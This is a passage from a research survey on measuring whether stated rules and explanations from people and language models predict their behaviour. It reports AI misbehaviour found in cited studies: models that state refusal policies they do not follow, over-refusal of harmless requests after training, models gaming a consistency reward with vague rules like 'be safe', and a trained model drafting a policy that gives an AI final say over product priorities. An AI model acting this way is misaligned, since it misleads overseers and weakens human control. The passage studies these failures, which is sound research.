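These results are a reason for caution about F-AUROC, which is also an area under an ROC curve. Suppose 1.4% of changes are influential, and an explanation mentions all of them plus an equal number of irrelevant ones. Its F-AUROC is still 0.99, while its phi-CCT falls to 0.70. Siegel and colleagues consider it a drawback that phi-CCT depends on how rare influential changes are, but Oikarinen and colleagues consider a measure unreliable if it barely reacts to false positives when the concept is rare.

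In an experiment with random insertions, the number of irrelevant changes is arbitrary, so a model's score shouldn't depend on it. But someone reading a list of ten factors wants to know how many of them matter. A researcher can address both concerns by reporting the precision of the mentions alongside the two mention rates.

Some newer scores penalize breadth directly. *From Input to Output* (2026) scores descriptions of what a unit makes a language model more likely to write, and subtracts points for words that a description wrongly includes. The score can fall below zero if the penalty exceeds the credit.

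### What carries over to stated rules

The lesson about recall also applies to the consistency score, because that score is a form of recall. The items being classified are all the pairings of a case with a possible response. The respondent's actual responses correspond to the inputs that activate a neuron, and the rule's permitted sets correspond to the label. Recall is then the share of actual responses that the rule permits, which is the consistency score.

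Here, precision is the share of permitted responses that the respondent gave, and F1 combines precision and recall. In the four-rule example, F1 is 0.80 for Rule B, 0.72 for Rule C, 0.70 for "always red" and 0.67 for "it depends". The vacuous rule comes last, but not by much. With ten colour names instead of two, its F1 would be 0.18. A measure can therefore be sensitive to breadth and still score a vacuous rule fairly high, which is why Oikarinen and colleagues treat their tests as necessary but not sufficient.

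The failure of accuracy and AUC carries over less well, because it comes from neurons that are active on very few inputs, and a colour task with two answers has no comparable imbalance. The imbalance returns when respondents can write anything, because they then give only a tiny fraction of the possible responses.

Oikarinen and colleagues also start from a label known to be right or nearly right, so any broader label is worse. A stated rule, by contrast, may be too strict. If someone uses "red" and "white" interchangeably for half-coloured apples, changing the rule to permit both corrects it, and a good measure may reward the change.

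The tests also miss labels that are true but not distinctive. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined expert-written descriptions of 722 units in two language models and found that 101 of the units shared the label "plural nouns". The label could be accurate for each unit without distinguishing it from the others. McCann proposes checking whether a label helps a judge tell texts that activate one unit from texts that activate a similar one, but has not yet run this check. For stated rules, the equivalent check would be whether a rule fits the behaviour of the person who stated it better than it fits the behaviour of other respondents.

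### Broadening rules on purpose

Anyone who designs a score for stated rules can run a version of the extra-labels test on it:

1. Take each stated rule and fix its permitted sets.
2. Make several broader copies, each permitting one more response in a random half of the cases that the rule decides.
3. Score the original and the copies against the same answers.
4. Report how many rules score lower when broadened, and by how much.

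In the four-rule example, broadening half of Rule B's verdicts produces, on average, a rule like C. The scores change as follows:

| Measure | Rule B | Broadened on half the trials | Does it fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency score | 80% | 90% | no, it rises |
| Accuracy on decided trials | 80% | 80% | no |
| Score with chance credit for silence | 80% | 65% | yes |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.72 | yes |
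| Hit rate minus area | 0.30 | 0.15 | yes |
| Mutual information | 0.19 bits | 0.10 bits | yes |

When a rule lists factors, the experimenter can add some that are known to have no influence. If the selective explanation from earlier in this section mentioned eight more irrelevant changes, its Counterfactual Test score would stay at 70%, but its phi-CCT would fall from 0.58 to 0.44 and its F-AUROC from 0.80 to 0.75.

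When a language model does the scoring, the experimenter should also broaden the rule's wording, for example by adding "though context and lighting can matter too". The model might give the longer version a lower score just for its length, so the test needs a control that adds as many words without permitting anything new. If both versions' scores drop by the same amount, the cause is probably length.

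The experimenter should check separately how far the score falls. Mittal's penalty would pass this test easily when broadening makes a policy too vague to test, because it scores such policies as if the model had always broken them. If a rule gets no credit before it is broadened, its score may have no room to fall, as with "always red" scored against a respondent's own mix of answers. The experimenter should leave such rules out of the count, or a sound measure will seem to fail.

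## Which trivial rules should a stated rule have to beat?

When a scorer compares "always red" with the respondent's own mix of answers, it gets no credit, because anyone who knows the mix could predict just as well without hearing the rule. A scorer can make the same comparison with other baseline rules, some of them much harder to beat. A convenient measure is the share of the baseline's errors that the stated rule removes:

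gain = (stated rule's accuracy − baseline's accuracy) ÷ (1 − baseline's accuracy)

A gain of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no improvement. If the gain is negative, an observer would do better to ignore the stated rule. What a positive gain shows depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | What an observer needs in order to use it | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | the list of possible answers | The rule has some connection with the behaviour. |
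| The commonest answer | how often the respondent gives each answer | The rule distinguishes between cases. |
| The same answer as last time | the respondent's previous answer | The rule helps predict when the answer will change. |
| Someone else's rule | what another person or model says about the task | The rule fits this respondent in particular. |
| A rule inferred by an outsider | a record of the respondent's past answers | The respondent has added something to the record. |

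The baselines are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to beat, but "the same answer as last time" can be easy or almost impossible to beat, depending on the order of the cases.

### Coin flips and the commonest answer

For a fair comparison, every rule has to predict an answer on every trial. When a stated rule makes no prediction, the scorer can use the baseline's answer, since an observer would do the same. In the four-rule example, the respondent says "red" on 70 of 100 trials, so always predicting the most common answer is right 70% of the time.

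| Stated rule | Gain over coin flips | Correct after filling silent trials with "red" | Gain over "always red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: decides every trial | 0.60 | 80 | 0.33 |
| C: decides half the trials | 0.30 | 75 | 0.17 |
| D: "always red" | 0.40 | 70 | 0 |
| A: "it depends" | 0 | 70 | 0 |

Rule C is right on 40 of the 50 trials it decides. If the "red" answers are evenly spread, filling the other 50 trials with "red" adds 35 correct predictions, for a total of 75.

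The stronger baseline also changes which verdicts are worth giving. A verdict that is 60% likely to be right raises the score against coin flips but lowers it against "always red", because an observer would have done better by guessing red.

### The same answer as last time

If the respondent in the four-rule example gives the answers in random order, two consecutive answers match only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so repeating the last answer is a worse strategy than always saying "red". But if someone sees an apple at all 13 levels of colour, in order from white to red, and switches from "white" to "red" once, repeating the last answer correctly predicts 11 of the 12 answers after the first. Nemitz and colleagues avoided this problem by shuffling the drawings.

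In tests of explanations, an observer can often just predict that the model will repeat its answer, because the follow-up question closely resembles the one the model has just explained. In Hong and Roth's study, some follow-ups changed only a quantifier, as in "Do all birds fly?" and "Do some birds fly?" People predicted GPT-4's answers to these with 82% accuracy before seeing any explanation and 84% afterwards. Participants' comments suggest that many expected the same answer when the two questions were nearly alike.

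On follow-ups that reversed an assumption in the original question, accuracy was 36% without an explanation and 40% with one. That left plenty of room to improve, but an explanation of the first answer might not mention the condition that had changed.

The language-model judges in the same study also tended to repeat the original answer. Explanations reduced this most when the original answer was wrong. In those cases, GPT-4's explanations cut the repetition rate by 20 to 30 percentage points on follow-ups written by language models.

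### Correcting for explanations that give the answer away

An observer may also be able to guess the answer from the question alone. To correct for this, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, trained a T5 model to predict another model's answers, then subtracted its accuracy without the explanation from its accuracy with it.

They also wanted to limit the credit for explanations that simply restate the answer. If T5 could predict the answer from the explanation without seeing the question, they classed the explanation as leaking. They then calculated the gain separately for the two groups and took the plain average:

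LAS = ½ × (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for the others)

By this test, about 85% of the human explanations in the CoS-E data set leaked, as did about 97% of those in e-SNLI. The remaining 3% therefore determine half of the e-SNLI score. Even with the correction, an explanation that only restates the answer can earn a positive gain within the leaking group. This may be why LAS gave fairly high scores to the deliberately vacuous explanations in the study that introduced REV.

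An explanation that only restates the model's answer is less useful if the observer has to predict a different case. The observer can still assume that the model will give the same answer again, so they should know the original answer whether or not they see the explanation.

### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues built their measure this way. A second language model, the predictor, sees a question, the first model's answer and a new question. It predicts the answer to the new question once without the explanation and once with it:

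NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven data sets. Six data sets describe people such as heart patients, bank customers or employees, and the model has to predict an outcome, such as whether an employee will leave. The two people in each pair differ in at most two features. The seventh data set consists of dilemmas about self-driving cars. They averaged the results over five predictors.

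For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%. They gained 9.55 of a possible 27.5 points, removing 34.7% of the errors. Across the 18 models, NSG ranged from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. It rose steadily with size in the Qwen family but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models.

These averages include some failures. NSG averaged 42.8% on a diabetes data set but only 6.0% on the self-driving dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, meaning that its explanations made the predictions worse. For the ten models with published figures, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

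Part of the gain came from predictors learning when to expect the same answer again. When a model repeated its answer, the predictors wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% with it. If the models repeated their answers on more than about three-quarters of the pairs, the accuracy figures imply that the explanations made four of the five predictors worse at spotting changes. Researchers who use NSG should therefore report how often predicting "same answer as last time" is right, and score changed and unchanged answers separately.

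Mayne and colleagues also tried a weaker baseline for the Qwen models, in which the predictor saw only the new question and not the original answer. Explanations still helped, but Qwen 3 0.6B now had the highest gain instead of the lowest. It gave nearly the same answer to everything, which the predictors could not know without seeing how it behaved. The weaker baseline therefore makes the model most like "always red" appear to explain itself best.

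Perfect prediction may be impossible if a model gives different answers to the same question. To estimate the highest achievable score, the researchers asked two models the new questions repeatedly and calculated the score of a predictor that always gave the most likely answer.

| Model | NSG | Highest possible NSG | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 35.6% | 77.8% | 46% |
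| Gemma 3 27B | 34.9% | 91.0% | 38% |

The last column is the first column divided by the second, which is equivalent to the economists' measure of completeness. The two models have almost the same NSG, but Qwen's explanations achieved a larger share of what was possible. Inconsistent answers explain less than half of the shortfall for either model.

### Does Selten's objection apply?

NSG has the same form as Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters:

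kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

It also resembles (r − a)/(1 − a), the ratio Selten rejected because it gives a perfect score to a rule like "anything but green". The ratio uses the rule's own area as the baseline, so a broader rule needs a smaller gain over that baseline to get a perfect score.

NSG's baseline is the predictor's accuracy before it reads the explanation, so a vaguer explanation cannot change the baseline. An explanation like "It depends" should leave accuracy unchanged and score 0. When the model, cases and predictor are fixed, the denominator is the same for every explanation, so NSG ranks explanations in the same order as the plain gain in accuracy.

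The choice of formula matters more when the baselines differ. Claude Haiku 4.5's explanations added 7.51 points of accuracy and Claude Opus 4.5's added 7.38, but Opus has the higher NSG (28.4% against 26.8%) because its answers were easier to predict without explanations. These differences are within the margin of error, but they show that the ranking can depend on the formula. When the baseline is close to 100%, a tiny change in accuracy can also produce a large change in NSG. Readers therefore need both accuracy figures as well as the NSG.

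Kappa is only partly protected from Selten's objection, because its level of chance agreement depends on how often the rule gives each verdict. That level can also be lower than the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. If Rule B predicts "red" on 70 trials and "white" on 30, chance agreement is 58% and kappa is 0.52. Measured the same way, the gain over "always red", which is right 70% of the time, is only 0.33.

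### Someone else's explanation

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, for example by pointing out which features usually matter. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models in each family and excluded predictors related to the model that wrote the explanation.

| Family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another model's explanation | Advantage of own, in points |
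|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

The models' own explanations did better in every family by a statistically significant margin, but the borrowed explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the same gain. The predictors could therefore have learned most of what they did from another capable model that happened to agree on one answer.

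One example illustrates the remaining difference. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation gave most weight to her short time at the company, while Sonnet 4.5's emphasized that her pay and position were low for someone of her age and education. In the new case, the employee had been at the company longer and had a postgraduate education. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet 4.5 predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly anticipated a model's answer when they had that model's own explanation, but not when they had the other model's.

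The advantage doesn't prove that models can observe their own reasoning. In a summary of the study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues say that models may have introspective access to their decision criteria, or may have learned facts about their own behaviour during training. Either could make a self-description useful, so the distinction matters little to an observer who only wants to predict the model.

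For stated rules, a researcher can run the same test by shuffling the rules among respondents and checking whether each person's own rule predicts their answers better than the shuffled rule does.

### An outsider who knows the record

In the swap, the other model had given the same answer as the first on one question, but it had not studied the first model's behaviour. A tougher competitor is an observer who has seen many of the first model's past answers. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations with several such competitors. The benchmark covers 12 topics, such as hiring decisions and power seeking, and the task is to predict how likely a model is to answer "yes" to a new question. The two models tested, Flan-Alpaca and Vicuna, were small and are now long out of date.

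The table shows the average error, measured as KL divergence, which is 0 when the predicted probabilities match the real ones.

| Method of prediction | Flan-Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Average of past answers | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Answer to the most similar past question | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Average answer to the three most similar | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Logistic regression on past answers | 0.11 | 0.09 |
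| GPT-4, shown ten similar questions and answers | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4, also shown explanations of those answers | 0.09 to 0.10 | 0.08 to 0.10 |

The last row covers four kinds of explanation, including the models' own step-by-step accounts. GPT-4 did about equally well without them, as the row above shows, so the examples of past behaviour were responsible for the improvement over the average answer. If Mills and colleagues had compared the last row only with the average answer, the explanations would have seemed to reduce the error by a third or more.

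GPT-4 could use explanations when they were good. Mills and colleagues also had it predict the outputs of an artificial model whose formula they knew. A rough description of the formula reduced the error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights reduced it to 0.16. So the failure seems to come mainly from the real explanations, not from GPT-4's ability to apply them.

A newer study, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), trained the outsider. It introduced CHIVE, a system that finds unexpected behaviour in a model's replies to ordinary user prompts and edits the prompts to discover the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a small computer function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's two inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the system renamed them "a" and "b".

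Karvonen and colleagues used such results to train two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. They trained each model on about 24,000 examples of its own behaviour and, in a separate run, on the same number from the other model. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after training on the same data. An earlier study found a self-knowledge advantage for the same two models in a narrower task, and they are unsure why the results differ.

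These findings are compatible with the swap. A model's own explanation can beat one by an outsider who has seen a single answer, even if the model has no advantage over an outsider who has studied thousands of answers. CHIVE also tested yes-or-no predictions by trained models here, not the explanations that models normally write.

### Weak and strong observers

The outsider's ability matters as well as its information. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger judge's by about 15. The stronger judge was already more accurate without explanations. For example, when the follow-up question included extra facts, it was right 62.7% of the time, compared with 40.5% for the weaker judge.

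Mayne and colleagues found the same pattern. Their three weaker predictors gained 11 to 12 points, and the two stronger ones, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, gained about 5. The difference remains after dividing by the room for improvement, since NSG works out at roughly a third for the weaker predictors and just under a quarter for the stronger ones.

With CHIVE, an explanation could help or hurt depending on the observer. Karvonen and colleagues asked two Qwen models to explain their unexpected behaviour and gave the explanations to five observers, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The observers also saw the full conversation and had to predict the effect of an edit. The original models' explanations helped none of them. After the researchers trained the Qwen models on reports from CHIVE's investigations, the new explanations helped the weakest observers but made the strongest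 less accurate.

The trained models confidently described specific causes but were often wrong. Their descriptions still helped weak observers, but sometimes misled strong ones, who could already predict well from the conversation. Training would therefore have seemed to work in an evaluation with only weak observers and to do harm in one with only strong observers.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the type of task may explain why their results are less favourable than those of Mayne and colleagues. Mayne and colleagues asked models to classify people described by a short list of features, so an explanation can name the features that mattered. CHIVE deals with mistakes and oddities in long, messy conversations, where many details could be responsible. In either setting, the most relevant observer is the one who will rely on the explanation in practice. If a strong model will monitor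 another model, a gain for a weak predictor is not good evidence that the explanations will help.

### The baselines in the colour task

Suppose a participant in the colour task says that an apple must be at least 60% red to count as red, but answers "red" from 40% upward. With trials spread evenly over the 13 levels, the behaviour breaks the rule at 40%, 50% and 55% and matches it at the other ten, so the consistency score is 77%.

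| Rule | Levels matched, out of 13 | Stated rule's gain over it |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer as last time, levels shuffled | about 6.3 | 0.55 |
| Random answers | 6.5 | 0.54 |
| "Always red" | 8 | 0.40 |
| Another participant's stated threshold | about 9.7 | 0.1 |
| The participant's own stated threshold | 10 | – |
| Threshold fitted to the participant's answers | 13 | cannot be beaten |

"Always red" matches eight levels, and the stated rule corrects two of its five errors, for a gain of 0.40. This participant closely resembles the average for people who stated their rule first, whose actual threshold of 33% means saying "red" from 40% on these levels. Someone with the average thresholds of people who stated their rule afterwards (52% stated, 26% actual) has the same consistency score, also agreeing with their rule on ten levels. But they say "red" on nine levels, so the gain over "always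 red" is only 0.25.

The figure for another participant's rule assumes that stated thresholds follow a bell curve with the published average of 60% and standard deviation of about 23 points. A threshold drawn from this curve matches 9.7 levels on average, almost as many as the participant's own. Any threshold above 5% and up to 60% would do at least as well. The stated rule correctly predicts that the participant will call mostly red apples red, but it reveals little about how this participant differs from others.

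The fitted threshold matches all 13 levels because the scorer chose it after seeing the answers. Its score is the highest any threshold could get on those answers. If a less regular participant's best threshold matched only 11 levels and "always red" matched 8, a stated threshold that matched 10 would have gained two of the three matches that a threshold could add to "always red". Using the best threshold's score, the scorer can distinguish matches lost because the participant stated the wrong threshold from matches lost because no single threshold fits the behaviour.

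But the fitted score doesn't test what the participant said, because the stated threshold plays no part in calculating it. The score would be 13 out of 13 whether the participant stated 40%, 60% or 100%. The close match that Nemitz and colleagues found with fitted thresholds therefore shows that a threshold describes people's answers well, but not that people knew which threshold they were using.

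Comparing the stated threshold with a fitted one is fair if the scorer fits the threshold to some answers and tests both on others. Each person in the study judged 90 drawings, so a scorer could find the best threshold for 45 chosen at random, then compare it with the stated one on the other 45. The stated threshold could then score higher, especially if the participant had judged only a few drawings before the test. If someone states a threshold of 60% but switches at 33%, 45 answers would almost certainly be enough for the fitted threshold to score higher.

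## Do the penalties punish honest uncertainty or reward bluffing?

Most of the corrections in the earlier sections score "it depends" at or near the bottom, even when it is true. Suppose someone looks at a drawing of a half-red apple and sometimes says "red" and sometimes "white", and nothing about the drawing or the situation explains the difference. "It could go either way" is then the right description, and a precise threshold would be wrong. A scorer who calls this person unfaithful for saying so penalizes a true report.

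The objection is a good reason not to call an honestly uncertain answer "unfaithful", but the low score is still justified. An observer who hears "it could go either way" still can't predict the next answer, so the statement is not very informative, however honest it is. A scorer can report faithfulness and informativeness as separate numbers. The table shows four invented respondents who each answer "red" or "white" to 100 drawings. Its last column gives the highest expected difference for any rule stated in advance.

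| What the respondent says | What the respondent does | Consistency score | Area | Consistency minus area | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It depends" | answers at random | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| States a threshold | answers at random | 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| "It depends" | follows a threshold | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| States a threshold | follows it | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The single score is 0 for an honest answer, a bluff and an unhelpful answer. Reporting consistency and area side by side exposes the bluff, because only the bluffer has violations, but it doesn't distinguish the two respondents who say "it depends". To tell them apart, the scorer also needs to know how predictable their behaviour is, which the scorer can test by repeating the same drawings. Even then, the respondent who follows a threshold may not be hiding anything, since people can follow a rule without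 knowing it.

A report of random behaviour can also be exact, as in "I say red about 70% of the time, whatever the drawing." In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can learn to give such reports. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, to write out sequences of flips for 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. For half of the coins, the training data also gave the probability. For 40 of the others, they then rewarded the model for stating a probability that matched its own flips, using a logarithmic score so that exaggerating a coin's bias would lower the reward on average. On ten coins left out of that step, the match between the stated and actual rates rose from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is exact and 0 is no better than giving the average rate for every coin.

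### "It depends on X, and here is how"

When behaviour depends on context rather than chance, the respondent may be able to say how. Suppose someone calls an apple red once 40% of it is red, but calls a plain shape red only once 60% of it is. "It depends" has an area of 1, and so does "it depends on whether the thing is usually red", which names the factor but not its effect. "40% for things that are usually red, 60% for everything else" has an area of 0.5 and no violations. This rule describes as much context-dependence as "it depends" does, and a penalty for vagueness doesn't lower its score.

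In the audit of chatbots' safety policies, GPT-4.1 gave an answer of this kind about copyright. Its stated policy was to comply with requests for public-domain works, licensed material, short fair-use excerpts and factual details about a work. A scorer can usually check a request against conditions like these.

The experimenter has to allow such answers. The colour study used a single slider, so the person with two thresholds could only have stated a rule they would break.

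### Prompts that demand specifics

In the audit prompt, Mittal asked the model for concrete, testable criteria and ruled out "context matters" as an answer, so the model had to write "I refuse when" and name a condition. The prompt ended with a warning that Mittal would test the model's actual responses against its answers. The model could describe its default behaviour as "it depends", provided it went on to describe that default.

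Mittal cautions that this format may push models towards more explicit or absolute commitments than they would otherwise make, which would exaggerate their inconsistency. The results contain some likely examples. All four models claimed to refuse every request in a category labelled as dangerous advice about poisoning animals, but the test prompts included a request to name ten endangered fish and explain how to catch them. Consistency scores in that category ranged from 0.21 to 0.72. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B claimed to refuse all religious proselytizing, then complied with almost every prompt.

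The question presented religion as a safety matter, which may have suggested the answer. Mittal instead attributes the mismatch to a gap between how models describe themselves and how training has made them behave. The audit didn't also elicit the policies with a less demanding prompt, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

In a small pilot, Mittal tried a variant that asks for examples before the policy. The model describes one request in the category that it would answer, one that it would never answer, and the key difference between them. After naming a request it would answer, a model would contradict itself by claiming to refuse everything. But a model that does refuse everything has to invent an exception, so this variant could err in the opposite direction. Mittal doesn't report how the two prompts compare.

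### Why people give answers that are too precise

People also face pressure to be specific, some of it from listeners. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) told people that the United Nations had 159 member countries in 1987, then asked them to choose between two estimates of that number. About 90% preferred "140 to 150", which is wrong, to "50 to 300", which is right.

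Speakers seem to favour informative answers over accurate ones. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997), 43 people answered 42 general-knowledge questions with ranges they were supposed to be 95% sure of. Only 43% of the ranges contained the truth. To reach 95%, the typical person would have had to make every range 17 times as wide. Yaniv and Foster point out that a listener can tell at once whether an answer is informative, but often learns much later, if ever, whether it was correct.

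Overconfidence alone could produce ranges that are too narrow. To separate it from the wish to be informative, Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, asked 24 students how sure they were of each answer. The students answered 40 numerical questions, half of them very hard, with ranges as wide as they liked. From each student's answers, the researchers estimated the lowest confidence that student normally accepted, which averaged about 70%. On the very hard questions, confidence was below the student's own minimum for 45% of answers, compared with 27% on the moderately hard ones. The students could have widened any of these ranges, so they were knowingly giving answers more precise than they could support.

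Another group of 24 could also answer "don't know". They did so on 45% of the very hard questions and 30% of the others, and 17% of their answers overall fell below their own minimum, half the rate in the first group. A second way of estimating the minimum gave higher figures but the same pattern. The answers they still gave to the very hard questions were hardly more accurate, at 39% correct against 37%. Allowing "don't know" therefore removed many answers that people doubted, but not the ones they were wrongly sure of.

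These experiments concern facts, not people's own rules, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, wider ranges did go with larger errors, and Yaniv and Foster suggest that people use a range to signal roughly how far off they might be, not to guarantee that it contains the truth. Someone who states a threshold of 60% may similarly mean "about 60%", in which case a "red" at 55% hardly breaks the rule.

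### Asking first or penalizing afterwards

How far a penalty encourages bluffing depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose a scorer gives 1 point for a correct verdict, subtracts k points for a wrong one, and gives 0 for silence. A respondent whose verdict has a probability p of being right expects p − k × (1 − p) points, so stating it pays whenever:

p > k ÷ (1 + k)

Mittal's zero for missing policies corresponds to k = 0, where any guess has a better expected score than no answer. With two possible answers, subtracting area corresponds to k = 1, so someone who is 55% sure of every verdict does best by stating a definite rule, and will break it 45% of the time. With k = 4, giving a verdict improves the expected score only when confidence is above 80%.

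People respond to such incentives. When Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, paid more for precise correct answers, people were willing to give precise answers they were less sure of. A scorer can remove the choice between bluffing and not answering by asking for a probability with each verdict and applying a logarithmic score to it.

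A penalty can't cause bluffing if respondents don't know about it and nobody trains a model on the results. It then affects only how readers interpret the score. Asking for specifics, however, changes the stated rule. It can draw out details that the respondent knew but hadn't mentioned, or lead the respondent to invent some.

An experimenter can find out which happened by asking an open question, then a single follow-up such as "Can you say when you would give each answer?", and keeping both replies. In the four-rule example, suppose the respondent first states Rule C, which decides 50 trials, then gives verdicts on the other 50 after the follow-up. If about 40 of the new verdicts match the behaviour, the respondent had more to tell. If about 25 match, they were guessing. Penalizing only the first reply would treat both respondents the same.

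### Abstract priorities and concrete choices

A true statement can also look false if the scorer translates it badly. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed the existing PRISM data set. Its 1,396 participants first rated how important seven qualities of an AI's answers were to them, including factuality, safety and creativity. They then wrote prompts, received answers from up to four models, and rated each answer out of 100. If stated priorities govern ratings, people who put factuality first should reward factual answers more than other people do.

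Whether they appeared to do so depended on how the researchers measured the qualities. One method used features of the text, such as the density of numbers and capitalized words as a stand-in for factuality. By this measure, a higher priority added an average of only 0.09 rating points to the weight on the matching quality, which could be chance. The other method used different participants' opinions of the model that had written the answer. In an analysis that included both measures, the effect of priorities was 0.85 points with these opinions and zero with text features. A scorer who had only the text features might have concluded that people don't know what they value.

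The second result partly reflects a general impression of quality rather than self-knowledge, because models that people thought were good on one quality usually seemed good on the others too. After Chen and colleagues removed this general impression, a smaller effect of 0.29 points remained.

Concrete statements were more useful for concrete features such as length. Longer answers generally got higher ratings, but people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight. How people ranked the seven abstract qualities had no detectable relation to the weight they gave length. Length also counted for more when the prompt was long or the topic controversial, so "It depends on what I'm asking" would have been a true report.

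The stated priorities contained some truth but gave an observer little help in predicting answers. A statistical model with no information about individual participants put pairs of answers in the right order 65.8% of the time, and adding the priorities did not detectably improve that result.

### Training a model until its rules and behaviour agree

Training a model on a consistency score gives it a much stronger incentive than testing it once does. In their second experiment, Pres and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe in two or three sentences how it handles a category of request, such as privacy requests. In separate conversations, the model answered requests from that category. The same model, prompted to act as eight judges with conflicting moral views, then decided whether each answer followed the rule. The researchers expected the judges to agree about a precise rule and disagree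 about a vague one, and used the judges' average verdict as the reward. They could apply this reward to the rules, the behaviour or both.

Afterwards, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without seeing the rule. The third column of the table is calculated from the other two figures. The last column is the NSG, the share of errors that the rule removes.

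| Training | Accuracy without the rule | Accuracy with the rule | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | about 71% | −0.09 |
| Rules changed to fit behaviour | 73.2% | about 95% | 0.81 |
| Behaviour changed to fit rules | 78.5% | about 72% | −0.29 |

Training only the behaviour cut the failure rate on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, from 15% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. The behaviour also became easier to predict without the rule, and reading the rule made Gemini's predictions less accurate. Training the rule and the behaviour together gave an NSG of 0.66 and a failure rate of 3.5%.

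The reward allows this because it depends only on whether the response falls inside the permitted set, P(x). The untrained rules were vague, so they permitted many responses. Training can satisfy a vague rule by moving the model towards responses that almost any rule would permit, such as politely refusing anything doubtful. An observer can expect that from a cautious assistant without reading its rule. In a comparison run, the researchers rewarded the model for answers it endorsed itself, with no stated rule, and Gemini's accuracy without the rule rose even further, to 81.5%.

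A model can also raise the reward by making P(x) larger. In earlier attempts, models often ended up stating "be safe" for every category. To counter this, Pres and colleagues asked for testable criteria in at most three sentences and told the judges to reject any rule irrelevant to the request. When training behaviour, they added a separate reward for not refusing needlessly.

Even so, some of the trained rules were odd. When asked how it handles requests about human control over AI, the model produced a rule against explaining how to hack credit card systems or describing suicide methods. It then drafted a company policy giving an AI assistant the final say over product priorities, and all eight judges found this consistent with the rule. Taken literally, the rule excludes almost nothing about human control over AI. Rules like this may still have helped Gemini, since a reader who takes the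 list of refusals as complete will expect the model to comply with any milder request. That accurately describes lax behaviour, which is useful to an auditor, but it isn't a sign of a good policy.

The reward also fails if the training requests test only one side of a rule. Another small model, Qwen3-8B, complied with nearly everything, so vague and specific rules could earn similar rewards. Training did little to make its rules useful for prediction.

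Pres and colleagues would have preferred judges that estimate how likely each response is under the rule, as in the coin experiment. The estimates from their small judge models varied too little to train on, so the researchers switched to yes-or-no verdicts, which they regard as the biggest limitation. If such estimates became reliable, developers could subtract the likelihood that a judge assigns to the response without the rule, and a rule like "Be safe" would then score almost nothing.

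### The same terms for people and models

When a study compares people with models, a difference in how the experimenter collects the rules can look like a difference in honesty. One example is length, since each sentence can add a condition that narrows the rule or an escape clause that loosens it. Models readily write several paragraphs, while people's written comments on a conversation in PRISM had a median of 25 words. Giving both groups the same instructions and a limit of three sentences removes much of the difference in length.

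Every person and model should also get the same follow-up question, however clear their first reply seems. If the experimenter presses only the people for details, their rules will become more specific and easier to break. Both groups should have a "don't know" option. The scorer should code a model that says it can't share its policy the same way as a person who leaves the box blank, because neither has given a rule.

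Coders shouldn't know whether a person or a model wrote each rule. Otherwise, they might add an unstated "and otherwise white" to a person's rule "if at least 60% of it is red, I call it red", but take the same rule literally from a model. Since writing style can reveal the source, the experimenter can put the rules into a common format. To check that this worked, the experimenter can then test whether the coders guess the source better than chance.

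Automatic coding needs a similar check. Chen and colleagues used keyword rules to find requests for shorter answers, then had an independent coder read 222 comments without seeing the rules or their output. Of the requests the keyword rules flagged, 77% were genuine, but the rules found only an estimated 22% of all such requests. If people phrase their stated rules less directly than models do, an automatic coder like this will make people look vaguer than they are.

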